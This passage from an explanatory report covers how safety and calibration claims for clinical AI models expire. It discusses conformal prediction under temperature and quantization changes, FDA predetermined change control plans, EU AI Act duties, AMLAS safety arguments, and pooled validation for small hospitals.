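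Howerton and Lessler propose adding the absolute values, which gives a total error of 600 in this example. This sum is useful as a warning but pessimistic as a forecast, because the net error would reach 600 only if one of the errors changed direction. If one error disappeared, the net error would be 300. The separate figures are more useful for a safety claim because they show what would happen after a particular repair. The same applies to the conversation and environment errors in OpenAI's forecasts.

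Analysts can't observe what would have happened under the assumed scenario, so they have to estimate it. Howerton and Lessler tested three ways to do this on simulated epidemics in 50 places. The first and simplest judged each projection only where the real vaccination rate came closest to the assumed one, but its results were biased because the rates still differed enough to matter. The second estimated the missing outcomes from places with other vaccination rates. The third reran each model at the real vaccination rate and estimated how its error changed with that rate. The second and third methods estimated the average error more accurately, but the second reproduced the full spread of errors in only 10 of 20 comparisons and the third in only 14.

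The simulation also assumed perfect measurements. In a real hospital, a labelling error could cancel either of the other two errors, so the split also requires audited outcomes.

### When a recalibration expires

A recalibration can become invalid even if the patients, the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only two settings for running eight small language models. *Temperature* determines how strongly a model favours its most likely answers, and *quantization* stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

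The method used here is *conformal prediction*, which produces a list of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, in this case 90%. The developer sets a cut-off using questions with known answers, and the list includes every answer to which the system assigns a probability above the cut-off.

The guarantee can fail if the temperature changes. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the cut-off is 8%, so all three are on the list. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, giving about 78%, 20% and 2%. The third answer drops off the list, so if it is the right one, the list now misses it. An accuracy test would show no change because the ranking is the same.

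The table shows how often the list contained the right answer, averaged over the eight models, when they ran with four-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5. MMLU-Pro, the set of exam questions from the section on graders, had the largest drop.

| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
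| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On a fourth dataset, the average changed by only a few points. With some combinations of model and settings, the lists contained the right answer more often than intended. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no rule for predicting the size or direction of the change, so a developer has to test each new configuration.

A developer who doesn't know which settings will be in use can calibrate for each of them and choose the most cautious cut-off. In the experiment, this brought the figure back to at least 90% in nearly all cases, but it made the lists longer and therefore less useful. It is simpler to fix the settings, name them in the claim and test again when they change. The experiment covers only multiple-choice and classification tasks, so it doesn't show how much a similar change would degrade a hospital's risk score.

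Many companies build products on another company's language model, and the supplier may change it. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The paper creates no duties, and the FDA is accepting comments on it until 19 October.

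### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

If a claim expires with every change, each update needs new evidence. In the US, a manufacturer must generally also apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can be such a change. A December 2022 law allows an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer's application describes future updates and how they will be tested. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again.

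FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this to AI. It is guidance and not binding, unlike the law behind it. A plan has three parts, shown here with an invented plan for a sepsis alert:

| Part of the plan | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The exact changes and the performance expected after them | Refit the model once a year to each hospital's records, with the same inputs |
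| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will make and test each change, with pass marks set in advance | Test on the latest six months of audited records; the lower 95% limit for the share of sepsis cases caught must be at least 55% |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests limit the risks | Earlier alerts may have changed the records, so include patients whose alerts the hospital withheld |

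The plan can cover both manual and automatic updates. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it must state whether each update is manual or automatic, how often updates will happen, and whether they will be the same everywhere or differ between sites. A plan can therefore allow local recalibration, but the manufacturer can't use it to ask for general permission to improve the model. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) reports that the FDA recommends a "limited number" of specific modifications.

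Suppose the refitted alert catches 63% of 200 sepsis cases at a large hospital. The 95% interval runs from 56% to 70%, so the update passes. At a small hospital it also catches 63%, but of only about 50 cases, so the interval runs from 50% to 76% and the update fails. The manufacturer then has to keep the old version or collect more cases, and can't lower the pass mark after seeing the result. The FDA treats a failure to meet preset criteria as a possible deviation from the plan, and a significant change made outside the plan would probably need a new application. Selling a device that deviates from its plan can lead to seizure of the device or a court order.

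The FDA also guards against a slow decline over many updates. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA cleared, before any updates under the plan. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent.

The FDA recommends a label informing users that the device has a change plan. After each update, the label should describe the update, the data behind it and the device's current performance. A hospital needs this information to know which version its own safety claim covers.

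The FDA advises that test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. This shows whether a model sold to every hospital works in unfamiliar places, but it fits local recalibration poorly. A model fitted to Hospital B's records is meant to work at Hospital B, and good results elsewhere wouldn't show that it does. Testing on later patients from Hospital B, together with patients from similar hospitals, would be better, and the manufacturer can propose this in its application to the FDA.

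The plans are also optional, and a manufacturer that has one doesn't have to make the planned updates, so a model can become outdated without the manufacturer violating its plan. Manufacturers usually can't use a plan to change a device's intended use. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has published similar guidance for all medical software, and it also assumes that the intended use stays the same, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

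Some clinical software isn't a medical device under US law. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that gives doctors recommendations. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that the FDA no longer discusses whether a decision is urgent or how likely doctors are to trust the software too much. More products can now avoid device regulation, and their makers can recalibrate them without an FDA plan or application.

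### European duties and a structured safety argument

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. The provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification". When a system continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and the first assessment covered them. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so before a major local refit it should find out whether the change would count as substantial.

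The Act also deals with changes in the setting, which an FDA change plan leaves largely to other rules. Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks. Training and test data must reflect the place and circumstances in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. None of these duties sets a maximum failure rate.

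The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

A developer can meet such duties and still have no clear argument that the system is safe. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, helps developers write one. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the full system. At each stage, the developer writes down a claim, the evidence for it, and why the evidence supports it.

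For the dosing software, a limit on overdoses in the whole system becomes a requirement on the model, such as a maximum error for patients with kidney failure. The developer then has to show that the data include enough of these patients, and test the model on data not used in training. At the deployment stage, the developer checks what happens when the model is wrong or receives an incorrect patient weight. If the software moves to another hospital, the developer can use the written argument to identify which evidence depended on the old one. However, AMLAS doesn't supply the missing numbers, and a well-organised argument can still depend on incorrectly labelled data.

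### Sites too small to test

Swaminathan and colleagues point out that full validation at every site is beyond the resources of most small hospitals. More money would not solve this, because these hospitals have too few patients. For example, an intensive care unit with five beds that are 80% full and an average stay of four days treats 365 patients a year. If one in ten has the outcome, collecting 100 events would take nearly three years, and observing 30,000 patients without a failure would take 82 years.

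Swaminathan and colleagues propose looking for causes of error that carry over between sites. In one example, a model overestimated the risk of delirium in intensive care, possibly because hospitals differ in whom they admit and how they sedate patients. If sedation is the cause, a small unit can compare its practice with that of the home setting before it has recorded any outcomes. In another example, a model for an irregular heartbeat, built on people in the community, underestimated the risk for stroke patients at an academic hospital. A similar hospital could expect the same error. But a safety claim is weak if it rests on an unconfirmed cause.

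Small sites can also pool their data. The clustered-data guideline describes fitting the model on all hospitals but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital. The spread of the results shows how much performance may differ at a new hospital.

Pooling helps with recalibration as well. Suppose hospitals in a network need an average intercept shift of −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between them. A small hospital's own data suggest −1.0, but with a standard error of 0.4. A standard compromise gives the local figure a weight of

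0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.2

The combined estimate is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × (−1.0) = −0.44, with a standard error of about 0.18 instead of 0.4. This works if the hospital resembles the others, but corrects too little if the hospital is unusual.

For rare failures, a pooled record describes the average hospital in the pool. A hospital that supplied 300 of 30,000 patients and has a true failure rate of 1 in 300 still has a 37% chance of recording no failures. So the supplier can make the claim for the network, while each hospital checks that it meets the claim's conditions: the same version and settings, the same definitions, and inputs recorded in the same way. If a hospital also reviews 30 local cases and finds no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%. This is enough to rule out a badly broken data feed, but not to show a rate anywhere near 1 in 10,000.
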